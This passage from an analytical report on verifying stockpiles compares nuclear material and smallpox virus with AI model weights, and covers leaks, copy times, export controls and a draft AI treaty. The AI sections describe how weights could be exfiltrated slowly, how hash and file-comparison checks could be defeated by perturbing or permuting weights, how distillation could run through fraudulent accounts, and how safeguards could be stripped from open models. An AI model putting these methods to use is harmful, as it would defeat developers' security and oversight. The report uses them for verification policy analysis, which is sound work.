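The samples showed more clearly that the declaration was false than how much plutonium it left out. The extra material might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it could be several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. Göttsche writes that the IAEA concluded there were kilogram quantities, but the agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) left open whether it was "grams or kilograms". Albright, who also drew on intelligence, estimated that North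 Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* gives a worst case of 8 to 9 kilograms from the larger reactor.

### The waste sites and the fuel rods

More waste samples might have settled the amount. In autumn 1992 the IAEA received intelligence about two camouflaged sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste. Satellite photographs of one showed a concrete structure with round and square holes, a layout typical of Soviet-designed waste stores. In later photographs, earth and landscaping covered the structure. The other site was a building near the reprocessing plant that had two storeys in early photographs. North Korea had since piled earth around the lower storey, and trenches suggested that pipes connected the building to the plant.

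Inspectors had visited this building in September 1992, before they had the photographs. They saw one storey, under military control, and had no equipment that could detect a basement. When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and that the request relied on information from a third party. In February 1993 the agency demanded a *special inspection*, which gives inspectors access beyond the routine when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

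The fuel in the larger reactor was another way to check North Korea's declaration. North Korea claimed that almost all of it had been there since the reactor started in 1986. Fuel that had replaced an earlier load would have spent less time in the reactor, so the IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions and measure their irradiation. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly, using a new machine, and would not let inspectors select the rods. It later offered samples from the storage pond, but inspectors refused because nobody could then tell which part of the reactor a rod had come from. Without that information, they could not use measurements of the rods to determine reliably whether North Korea had replaced earlier fuel.

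### Estimating a reactor's output from its graphite

The graphite blocks also hold evidence of a reactor's past operation, and they stay in place when operators change the fuel. Fetter proposed using such evidence in 1993, with North Korea as one of his examples, and called the field *nuclear archaeology*. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Some neutrons also strike impurities in the graphite and turn them into other isotopes. The more neutrons the reactor has produced over its life, the more of these isotopes its graphite contains.

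For a rare isotope with a long half-life, the relationship is simple:

new atoms ≈ original atoms × σ × Φ

σ measures how readily the original atoms absorb neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. After a relatively short life for a production reactor, when Φ is around 10²⁰, about 5 in every 10,000 atoms of nickel-58 in the graphite will have become nickel-59. Ten times as many neutrons will produce ten times as much nickel-59. Inspectors would drill samples from many points, calculate the neutron exposure at each and use a computer model of the reactor to convert it into plutonium. As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. The Yongbyon reactor, at about 25 megawatts of heat, could therefore make some 7.5 kilograms in 300 days at full power.

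Fetter expected an error of about 10 per cent, mostly from gaps in what inspectors would know about the reactor's design and operation. Inspectors also could not tell by measurement whether a reactor had used its spare neutrons to make plutonium or tritium, another weapons material, because the total exposure would look the same. This matters mainly for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite.

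Researchers led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested a version of the method at Trawsfynydd, a commercial power station in Wales (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002, *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*). The team took 90 graphite samples from one reactor and measured the proportions of different titanium isotopes. Because the method compares isotopes of a single element, the team did not need to know how much titanium the graphite had originally contained. The operator supplied the reactor's design and fuel history but withheld its plutonium figures until the team had finished. The team's plutonium estimate was 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent, and was within 0.3 per cent of the operator's figure.

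If the standard error were really 5.2 per cent, a result that close would happen only about one time in twenty. Either the team was lucky or the method was more precise than the team had calculated. Even 0.3 per cent of 3.63 tonnes is 11 kilograms, which is more than one significant quantity of plutonium.

Wood and colleagues calculated that separate estimates for 13 Russian production reactors, each accurate to 5 per cent, would give a total accurate to about 1.4 per cent if their errors were independent, though they acknowledged that the errors would not be completely independent. The table applies the 1.4 per cent figure to an unofficial estimate of 125 tonnes for Russia's weapons plutonium. For North Korea, it uses Göttsche's very rough stock estimate of 35 kilograms and upper-bound error of 10 per cent.

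| Plutonium estimated | Amount | Error | Error in kilograms | Error in significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Trawsfynydd reactor | 3.63 tonnes | 5.2% | 189 | 24 |
| Russia's production reactors | 125 tonnes | 1.4% | 1,750 | 219 |
| North Korea | 35 kg | 10% | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Nuclear archaeology is most useful for small programmes. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) applies the graphite method to the Yongbyon reactor, but North Korea has since also enriched uranium. When Göttsche adds 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, with an uncertainty of 20 per cent, the total uncertainty rises to about seven warheads.

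Uranium enrichment is harder to reconstruct, because one plant can make either reactor fuel or weapons material. Inspectors can look for evidence of which it made in the tails, the depleted uranium left after enrichment. Making weapons-grade uranium removes more of the isotope uranium-234 from the tails than making reactor fuel does, by roughly a tenth. The amount in natural uranium can vary by as much as that, which complicates the comparison unless inspectors know which ore the plant used. Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, finds that tails can distinguish the two products even without this information, but that estimating how much a plant made is harder.

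### Why residues reveal quantities

The amount or composition of tails, reprocessing waste and altered graphite depends on how much material a plant has made. A government can move a few kilograms of plutonium to a secret store, but it also has to hide or explain these by-products, and any falsified records would have to match whatever residues inspectors could still measure. Fetter estimated that hiding a tenth of US production of highly enriched uranium would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium. Copying an AI model leaves no such by-product, so inspectors checking a first declaration of models could not estimate the number of copies this way.

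Residues can also reveal more than inspectors learned from them in 1992. Göttsche describes a simulation in which a state declares one reprocessing campaign but has carried out two, one 30 years ago and the other 10 years ago. By analysing several isotopes in the mixed waste, the researchers could recover the dates of both campaigns and how long each batch of fuel had been irradiated. If inspectors return to North Korea, they could try this method on the waste there.

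However, as at Tokai, even the government that produced the waste may not know how much plutonium is in it. In 1996 the United States estimated that 3.4 tonnes of its plutonium had gone into waste, and it later raised the estimate to 12.7 tonnes, partly by reclassifying material it already knew about. In 2009 its plutonium stock was still 2.4 tonnes (300 significant quantities) smaller than its records implied, and Göttsche says it is unclear whether the missing material ever existed.

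### Iraq and undeclared plants

South Africa and North Korea had at least shown inspectors the plants that made their material, which Iraq had not. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme there, some of it close to sites already under safeguards, as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment recounts in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

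PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* traces the Additional Protocol of 1997 to all three cases. Under the protocol, states also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as those next to nuclear plants. According to Baker, inspectors can visit suspicious places with much less political difficulty than under the old special inspections. Krawec describes an IAEA database that also collects news, scientific papers and other public material twice a day.

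Where the protocol is in force, the agency can draw the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, but only after resolving every anomaly it has identified. Baker found no known major failure of inspections under the protocol. But there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and an undiscovered plant would not appear in the record.

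## Smallpox virus, a material that can be regrown

In South Africa and North Korea, inspectors could estimate past production from the residues it left behind. They cannot do this for a virus, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a trace of an old one. Governments have nevertheless tried to control one virus, variola, worldwide. It causes smallpox, which was fatal in up to 30 per cent of cases. A campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated the disease, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

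Eradication ended the disease but left the virus in laboratory freezers. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of a history of the campaign, found no evidence that wild animals carried the virus. As of 1987, when the chapter was current, stored virus was the only credible source of new cases.

### From 75 laboratories to two

In 1975 WHO asked governments and the directors of 823 virus laboratories whether they held smallpox virus. Its staff also searched medical journals for papers on the virus and wrote to the laboratories that had published them. In 1976 WHO's assembly of member states asked governments to help compile an international register of stocks, and urged laboratories that did not need the virus to destroy it. These were requests, and WHO depended largely on the answers it received.

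Of 181 countries and territories, 176 replied. Seventy-four laboratories reported that they held the virus, and WHO counted a 75th in Beijing, although China had not answered. By July 1977, 57 of these laboratories had destroyed their stocks or transferred them to another. Third World Network, a campaign group, writes that by late 1978 every WHO member except Kampuchea (now Cambodia) had responded.

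An accident persuaded several of the remaining laboratories to give up their stocks. In August 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, in England, caught the disease and died. Eight European laboratories still held the virus at the end of that year, and five of them had given it up by the end of 1979. South Africa's health ministry objected for longer, until scientists had cloned the virus's whole genome as separate fragments of DNA, which researchers could study without keeping live virus.

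By the end of 1983, the only known stocks of smallpox virus were at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. Russia moved its samples to VECTOR, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). Governments decided in 1996 to destroy both collections in June 1999 but have kept them for what WHO calls essential research.

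Nobody could verify that these two collections were all that remained. Some virologists found variola in their freezers after declaring in good faith that they had none. Other stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. According to the WHO history, staff rarely clear out a whole freezer, and people forget what is in it as colleagues leave. The history says that neither WHO nor any other organisation can control such forgotten samples, and it does not rule out a secret stock kept for weapons. WHO also had no production figures from which to calculate how many samples should exist.

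### The vials at the National Institutes of Health

On 1 July 2014 a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was preparing to move laboratories off the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland. In a shared cold room he opened some cardboard boxes and found a vial labelled "variola". The 12 boxes held 327 glass vials, six of which contained smallpox virus. A joint CDC and FBI investigation, included in a supplement to NIH's *Draft Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, lists two vials dated 1947, two 1954 and two 1959.

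All six vials contained variola DNA, and CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reported that virus from two of them grew in tissue culture. The newest vials were 55 years old, so the virus had survived freeze-dried for at least that long.

The scientist who opened the boxes had worked in the cold room daily and had first seen them in 1992. Staff could not remember anyone locking the room, and it had no access log or inventory. In 1995 NIH safety officers received an anonymous tip that a senior official had once mentioned smallpox in the freezers, but they did not substantiate it.

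The United States had missed at least two opportunities to find the vials. In 1979 it had committed to keeping any remaining smallpox virus only at the approved repositories. A 2002 law then required laboratories to notify the government of dangerous pathogens on an official list, but NIH's registration left out the smallpox virus. In its own review, FDA (2016) acknowledged that it had not fully inventoried its laboratories in 1980, when WHO declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when the new rules took effect. It called the vials orphaned material, meaning that their owner had left without destroying them or passing them on.

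No known inventory had ever included the vials, so if someone had taken them in 2013, the records would not have shown the loss. By contrast, the plutonium stuck in the gloveboxes at Tokai showed up in the factory's accounts, which gave inspectors a reason to demand a search.

The only sign that anything might be missing at NIH was a gap in the box markings, which jumped from IIC to IIF. Investigators concluded that there might be at least two more boxes, but they could not determine from the markings what those boxes had held. An independent panel later failed to establish who had brought the vials to the cold room, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*. WHO reported that a search of US government laboratories found no more variola. The search at NIH did find improperly stored plague, botulinum and ricin.

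### The limits of counting vials

*Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a US National Research Council committee report, had criticised vial counts five years before the discovery. It explains that a thief could start a new culture with an undetectably small amount from one vial, without changing the number of vials or, for practical purposes, the volume in each. The committee concluded that relying on such counts created false security.

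The committee recommended counting living agents only when a laboratory shipped them elsewhere, but it wanted to keep quantity records for toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. Ricin, for example, cannot reproduce, so taking a gram from a bottle leaves a gram less. US rules already partly reflected this difference. Laboratories had to record both the initial and current quantity of each toxin, while for microorganisms in long-term storage they had to record the quantity acquired.

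The committee recommended keeping records instead of counts. The records should show which pathogens a laboratory has, where it keeps them, who has access to them and when, and what they are for, and should cover both material in use and archived stocks. The committee also considered requiring a second person to be present whenever anyone handled a dangerous pathogen, a practice borrowed from the handling of nuclear weapons. But it noted that even a careful observer might miss the theft of a tiny amount, and directors of high-containment laboratories feared that the extra person would make accidents more likely. The committee preferred to control access with electronic identity cards and records of everyone entering and leaving.

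The 2014 discovery nevertheless led officials to strengthen inventories. The FDA now requires a current electronic inventory and a named responsible person for every unit that stores hazardous biological material. Congress's audit office, GAO, lists inventory control among six key elements of managing such material. These measures are compatible with the committee's advice, because an inventory can help a laboratory keep track of what it holds. However, an inventory cannot show that nobody has taken a sample and grown more.

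### Quantities in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, has no equivalent of the significant quantity for plutonium. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) explains that the convention defines a biological weapon by the type and quantity of an agent and by whether these have a peaceful justification. A vaccine manufacturer might therefore lawfully hold far more of a pathogen than a weapons laboratory would need to start production.

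The convention also has no verification system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* included a section on thresholds, but its heading was in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed on. The heading was still in brackets in the group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1999), while the heading for declarations was not. A threshold might identify a stockpile too large for research, but a laboratory that stayed below it could grow more after the inspectors left.

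The protocol relied mainly on declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected violations. Its supporters hoped these would make governments less confident that they could hide forbidden work, even though inspectors could not account for every sample. More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed finishing it based on the chairman's draft.

The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, as Whitehair and Brugger recount. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, the American negotiator Mahley (2001) argued that the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Verification was again on the agenda of a working group in October 2025. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the convention is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, but expect that any effective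 version would need declarations, visits and inspections.

### Inspecting how the repositories work

Governments have settled on restricting smallpox virus to two sites and inspecting how those sites operate. Both use maximum-containment laboratories, where staff enter through airlocks, change all their clothes and shower on the way out. Fans keep the air pressure lower than outside, filters clean the exhaust air, and staff sterilise all waste. These measures are mainly meant to prevent accidental infection, but they also limit the ways a sample can leave. In the United States, staff who work with listed pathogens must also pass a government background check.

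WHO has had a mandate since 2007 to inspect each repository every two years. WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to the CDC in May 2017. Inspectors examined the inventory, logbooks, training records and engineering systems, and two of them entered the long-term store. They chose archived video of a material transfer and used it to check that staff had followed the written procedures. They found that trainers had not consistently signed the training records. Two representatives of the Russian repository attended as observers.

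The laboratory was closed for maintenance, so the inspectors saw no practical work in progress. Visiting during a closure lets them enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus, but they have to rely more on records and video. On their most recent visit to the CDC, which ended on 1 May 2026, the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

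Inspections have sometimes fallen behind schedule. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The inspections assess whether each repository stores and handles the virus safely and securely. Even when done on schedule, they cannot establish that no sample left a repository in earlier decades or that no third collection exists.

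### Rebuilding a virus from its sequence

Controls on samples become less useful once someone can make the virus without a sample. A virus's genome is a sequence of chemical units that scientists can read and store as text. The WHO history already predicted that molecular biologists could, with considerable effort, join cloned DNA fragments into a complete variola genome and recover the virus from it. WHO's smallpox advisory committee noted in 2021 that scientists in one country had reconstructed the virus that causes COVID-19 from its genetic sequence before that country reported its first case. WHO presented this as a way to develop tests and vaccines quickly.

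The same ability changes what destroying a sample achieves. CDC scientists sequenced the virus from the NIH vials before destroying the vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched. The officials could confirm that the vials and their contents were destroyed, but the genetic information remained. WHO's *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017) lists synthetic biology as one way smallpox could return, and WHO has rules for distributing, handling and synthesising variola DNA. These rules restrict the steps between a sequence and a live virus, because nobody can recall a sequence from everyone who has downloaded it.

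### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A theft of smallpox virus or AI model weights can leave the declared stock apparently untouched, so material accounting cannot be relied on to detect it. The NIH vials also suggest that an honest first declaration of model weights could be incomplete. A company might overlook a former employee's backup drive, just as NIH overlooked the boxes.

Someone with a stolen virus sample still needs a laboratory, suitable storage and the skill to grow it. The CDC and the Moscow institute each took more than three years to build and test new containment facilities. Containment is a safety requirement. Virologists in the 1950s handled variola on open benches, relying on vaccination for protection, but the WHO history suggests that a country resuming smallpox vaccination now would attract suspicion. A model file can be copied exactly in minutes or hours,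 and running it takes chips and some technical skill but no containment laboratory. Even a genetic sequence is less immediately usable than a model file, because someone has to turn it into a virus first.

Smallpox virus also had few legitimate uses after eradication. Many laboratories had kept it only to compare with samples from patients, so they lost little by giving it up. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from their models by running copies on many machines, often in several data centres. Two guarded sites could hold a model that nobody was using commercially, but could not serve one to hundreds of millions of customers.

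## Models that were leaked, released or export-controlled

Governments could confine smallpox virus to two sites partly because hardly anyone still needed it. Demand for AI models is far greater. At least one important model has leaked and developers have published many others, and these cases provide some record of what copying costs and what evidence it leaves.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, and the licence forbade commercial use. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another as they download it, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them, but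 the files kept circulating. Within weeks programmers had the smallest version running on laptops.

An inspection of Meta's files would not have revealed the leak, because the files had not changed. The leak became known because the leaker published the link. An investigator could also have drawn up a list of suspects from the people Meta had approved, and recorded who was sharing the files, because BitTorrent shows participants one another's network addresses. But if an approved researcher had quietly handed a drive to a foreign government instead, there would have been no public link and no addresses to record.

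### How long a copy takes

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which can be copied without any AI chips. Training the model, by contrast, took about 21 days on 2,048 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours, according to Meta.

Leading models have since grown. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits, a common way to shrink a model with some loss of quality, would reduce it to 1.4 terabytes.

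The time to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A byte is eight bits, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and a link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send it in 80 seconds. Such links are common inside data centres. A good home or office connection carries about one gigabit a second.

| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
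| Largest LLaMA, 2 bytes per weight | 130 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| One-terabyte model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits per weight | 1.4 terabytes | 3.1 hours | 112 seconds |
| Kimi K3, 2 bytes per weight | 5.6 terabytes | 12.4 hours | 7.5 minutes |

Real transfers are usually slower. A link running at 100 gigabits a second delivers 12.5 gigabytes a second, which is faster than most consumer drives can write, so the recipient would need several drives writing in parallel. A single portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second would take about 17 minutes to store a one-terabyte model.

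A thief might also copy the weights slowly. Sending one terabyte over 30 days takes a steady flow of only about 3 megabits a second, less than many high-definition video streams. Plutonium could similarly be removed gradually from a plant like Rokkasho, where a loss of 154 grams a week would be too small to notice. But those losses would add up in the plant's accounts, while the total from a slow leak of weights would be detectable only if someone had been measuring the outgoing traffic, which data centres could do.

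### The delivery of o3 to Los Alamos

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* described a plan to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at two other American nuclear weapons laboratories also use Venado. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that the supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3.

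The network has no connection to outside networks (it is *air-gapped*), so OpenAI could not send the file electronically. *The classified frontier* (2026) describes how a company representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security officers, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. The journalist Joshua Keating had reported the delivery on 2 April 2026, in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

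Probably few model transfers have had as many witnesses as this one. OpenAI still kept its own copy of o3 and continued to offer the model to customers. The guards who protected the drives on the road could not tell whether someone had made another copy before the briefcases were locked.

The delivery also left plenty of evidence because neither side wanted to hide it permanently. A government that wanted a secret copy might need only one employee with access and a portable drive, rather than a convoy. An inspector would have to rely on the employer's records of who had used the storage system, and the employer might be the suspected party under a treaty.

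### Open-weight releases

Developers who publish weights give up control of them deliberately. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that "open" can mean releasing the code, training data and weights, or only the weights. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further, but would struggle to recreate it from scratch.

Nobody knows how many copies of a popular open-weight model exist. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls adoption inherently hard to measure, because users can run the models without going through the developer. Download figures don't reliably show the number of copies, because one computer may download the same model many times, and a company may download it once and install it on a thousand machines.

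Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 100,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to longform.social, which took the figure from the commission's paper. That total excludes versions that companies made for themselves and never published.

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. In their joint report of 20 November 2026, they found that these models are widely used but often hard to track. They note that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

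The committees had to ask companies which models they were using, much as WHO had asked laboratories about smallpox virus. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They learned that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, including in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. An investigator looking for invoices or licence contracts would therefore have missed both companies.

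The report is political and argues for an American alternative to Chinese models. Its point about tracing does not depend on that argument, and the Stanford researchers had reached much the same view of how hard it is to measure adoption.

### Why recall fails

The chairmen compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone companies installed because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A radio on a mast stays there until someone takes it down, and an inspector can go and look at it. The chairmen think copies of a model are much harder to find.

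*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models in a product) and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Such rules could get a model out of government systems, since contractors have a reason to comply and auditors can check their machines, but they would not remove copies held by anyone else. Like other declarations, a bill of materials could also be incomplete or wrong, because a supplier might leave out a renamed model or not know where it came from.

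A developer that wanted to recall its model would have to identify everyone who had it, persuade them all to delete every copy, including backups, and find a way to check that they had. A single holder who refused could supply everyone else again. Companies that have built products on a free model would have good reason to refuse.

### Altered copies

A verifier allowed to search a computer would still have to recognise the model on it. The simplest test uses a *hash*, a short number that a standard program calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it, so a matching hash is very good evidence of an exact copy. A different hash is little evidence that the model wasn't copied, because someone could add a tiny random amount to each weight and leave the model's behaviour practically unchanged.

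Ordinary users also alter models, without meaning to deceive anyone, when they train them further on their own data or round the weights to save memory. In both cases the new weights usually stay close to the old ones, so an analyst who has both files can compare them number by number. A cheat could defeat this comparison by reordering the units inside the network and rearranging their connections to match. The model would give the same answers, but its file would look unrelated to the original. An analyst might still work out the new order by matching units between the two files.

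These tests all require the suspect file. A verifier who can only send questions to a model has to judge by its answers, which further training can change. Altered plutonium is easier to recognise than a retrained model, because dissolving or recasting it does not change its mix of isotopes. That is why the samples from North Korea could contradict the country's declaration.

Altering a model can also remove restrictions its developer built in. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that someone could remove the safeguards on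 Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A treaty that listed only the published version would not cover the more dangerous altered version.

### Distillation

A developer can also reproduce much of what a model can do without having its weights. In *distillation*, the developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights, so neither a hash nor a comparison of files would link it to the original. It is usually an imperfect imitation, and the developer still needs chips to train it.

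An early example combined distillation with a leaked model. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model further on 52,000 examples that they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. The whole project cost them less than $600. They had obtained the LLaMA weights from Meta with permission, but anyone with the leaked files could have done the same training.

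Companies now distil on a much larger scale. *The classified frontier* reports that Anthropic caught three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generating over 16 million conversations with its Claude models to use as training data. If each conversation contained 1,000 words of about six bytes, the text would total 96 gigabytes, less than a tenth the size of a one-terabyte model. It would also leave the data centre as ordinary replies to customers. Limiting outgoing data would therefore be less effective against distillation than against theft of the weights.

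Evidence of distillation comes from patterns of use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported large volumes of requests aimed at extracting its models' reasoning. In October 2026 the company stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them extract that reasoning. But the House report found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries, which make one large customer look like many small ones.

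Distillation may be easier for a treaty verifier to detect than copying, because the new model has to be trained, and a verifier who monitors chips might notice that. But the verifier may underestimate what a modest training run can produce, because the developer is using the outputs of a model that cost far more to make.

### The American rule of January 2025

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that export controls have been far less effective for software and data than for physical goods. Customs officers can open a container, but an encrypted file crossing a border looks like any other encrypted traffic.

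In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the first rule to put model weights themselves under export control. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 20,000 chips. Training the largest LLaMA model took roughly 5.5 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold.

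Exporters of such weights would have needed a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and a group of close allies. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The reasoning was that there was little point in guarding a model when people could already download a better one. Each release of a more powerful open-weight model would therefore have narrowed the rule.

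The department would have depended mainly on developers to apply for licences and keep honest records. To discover a secret transfer, it would have needed an informant, a network log or a copy that turned up abroad. But on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

### The 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

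On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 available to foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular leading AI model. The two products share the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards. The government was worried about a possible way to get round Fable's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software.

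The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's country, and calls this a *deemed export*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the licence requirement also applied to transfers within the United States and that violations would carry financial and civil penalties. The order exempted Anthropic's other models.

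Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its leading models to test before release.

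Anthropic could comply within hours because its customers had never received the weights. They had sent questions to computers that ran the model and received answers. Anthropic could also have found many breaches in its own records, which would show an account still getting answers after the cut-off, though not necessarily the user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for software that might still be sending requests to the models indirectly, and to keep records of when they stopped using the models.

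Neither the shutdown nor those records would have helped with a stolen copy, because someone running the weights on other machines would have had no account to close and would not have appeared in Anthropic's logs. The same order applied to Kimi K3 would have had even less effect, since anyone who had already downloaded it could have kept using it. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right points, such as a company that keeps its weights and sells access to them.

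### China's draft controls

China's government has encouraged open-weight releases while reserving the right to restrict them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping, in a July 2026 speech, praised open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters had reported nine days earlier that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. One option was to bar public release.

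In October the Chinese government announced draft export controls, which CNAS saw as a possible shift away from the country's long-standing support for open-weight models. Any control on sending weights abroad would be hard to enforce against a company that secretly supplied a foreign customer, because the company would still have its own copy. An unauthorised public release would be obvious at once, and the government could punish the company, but people abroad would already have the model.

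## A draft treaty and the models that already exist

Many finished models will already exist when any AI treaty takes effect, some of them on drives that nobody can trace. The treaty's drafters could ask governments to list those models, as the IAEA asks them to list nuclear material, or they could leave old models alone and restrict new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mostly takes the second approach. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction. Its draft treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems.

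### What the draft controls

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical agency would run the inspections. Within 120 days, each government would move all but its smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities. It would also give the agency a register of the chips in those facilities, listing their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing.

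The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a run uses and whether it starts a new model or continues an existing one.

| Operations in the run | First training of a new model | Further training, including any training of a model older than the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report needed | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Report and approval | Report and approval |
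| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Report and approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For runs that need approval, the developer would have to show the agency its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began.

The agency could also ask for the finished model and for *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Handing over a checkpoint creates another copy of the model that someone has to guard. Scher and colleagues bar inspectors from taking data out of the training facility, and governments from accessing models they did not train. But they also require the agency to give the United States and China everything relevant to compliance. They leave the details of monitoring to an annex that nobody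 has written.

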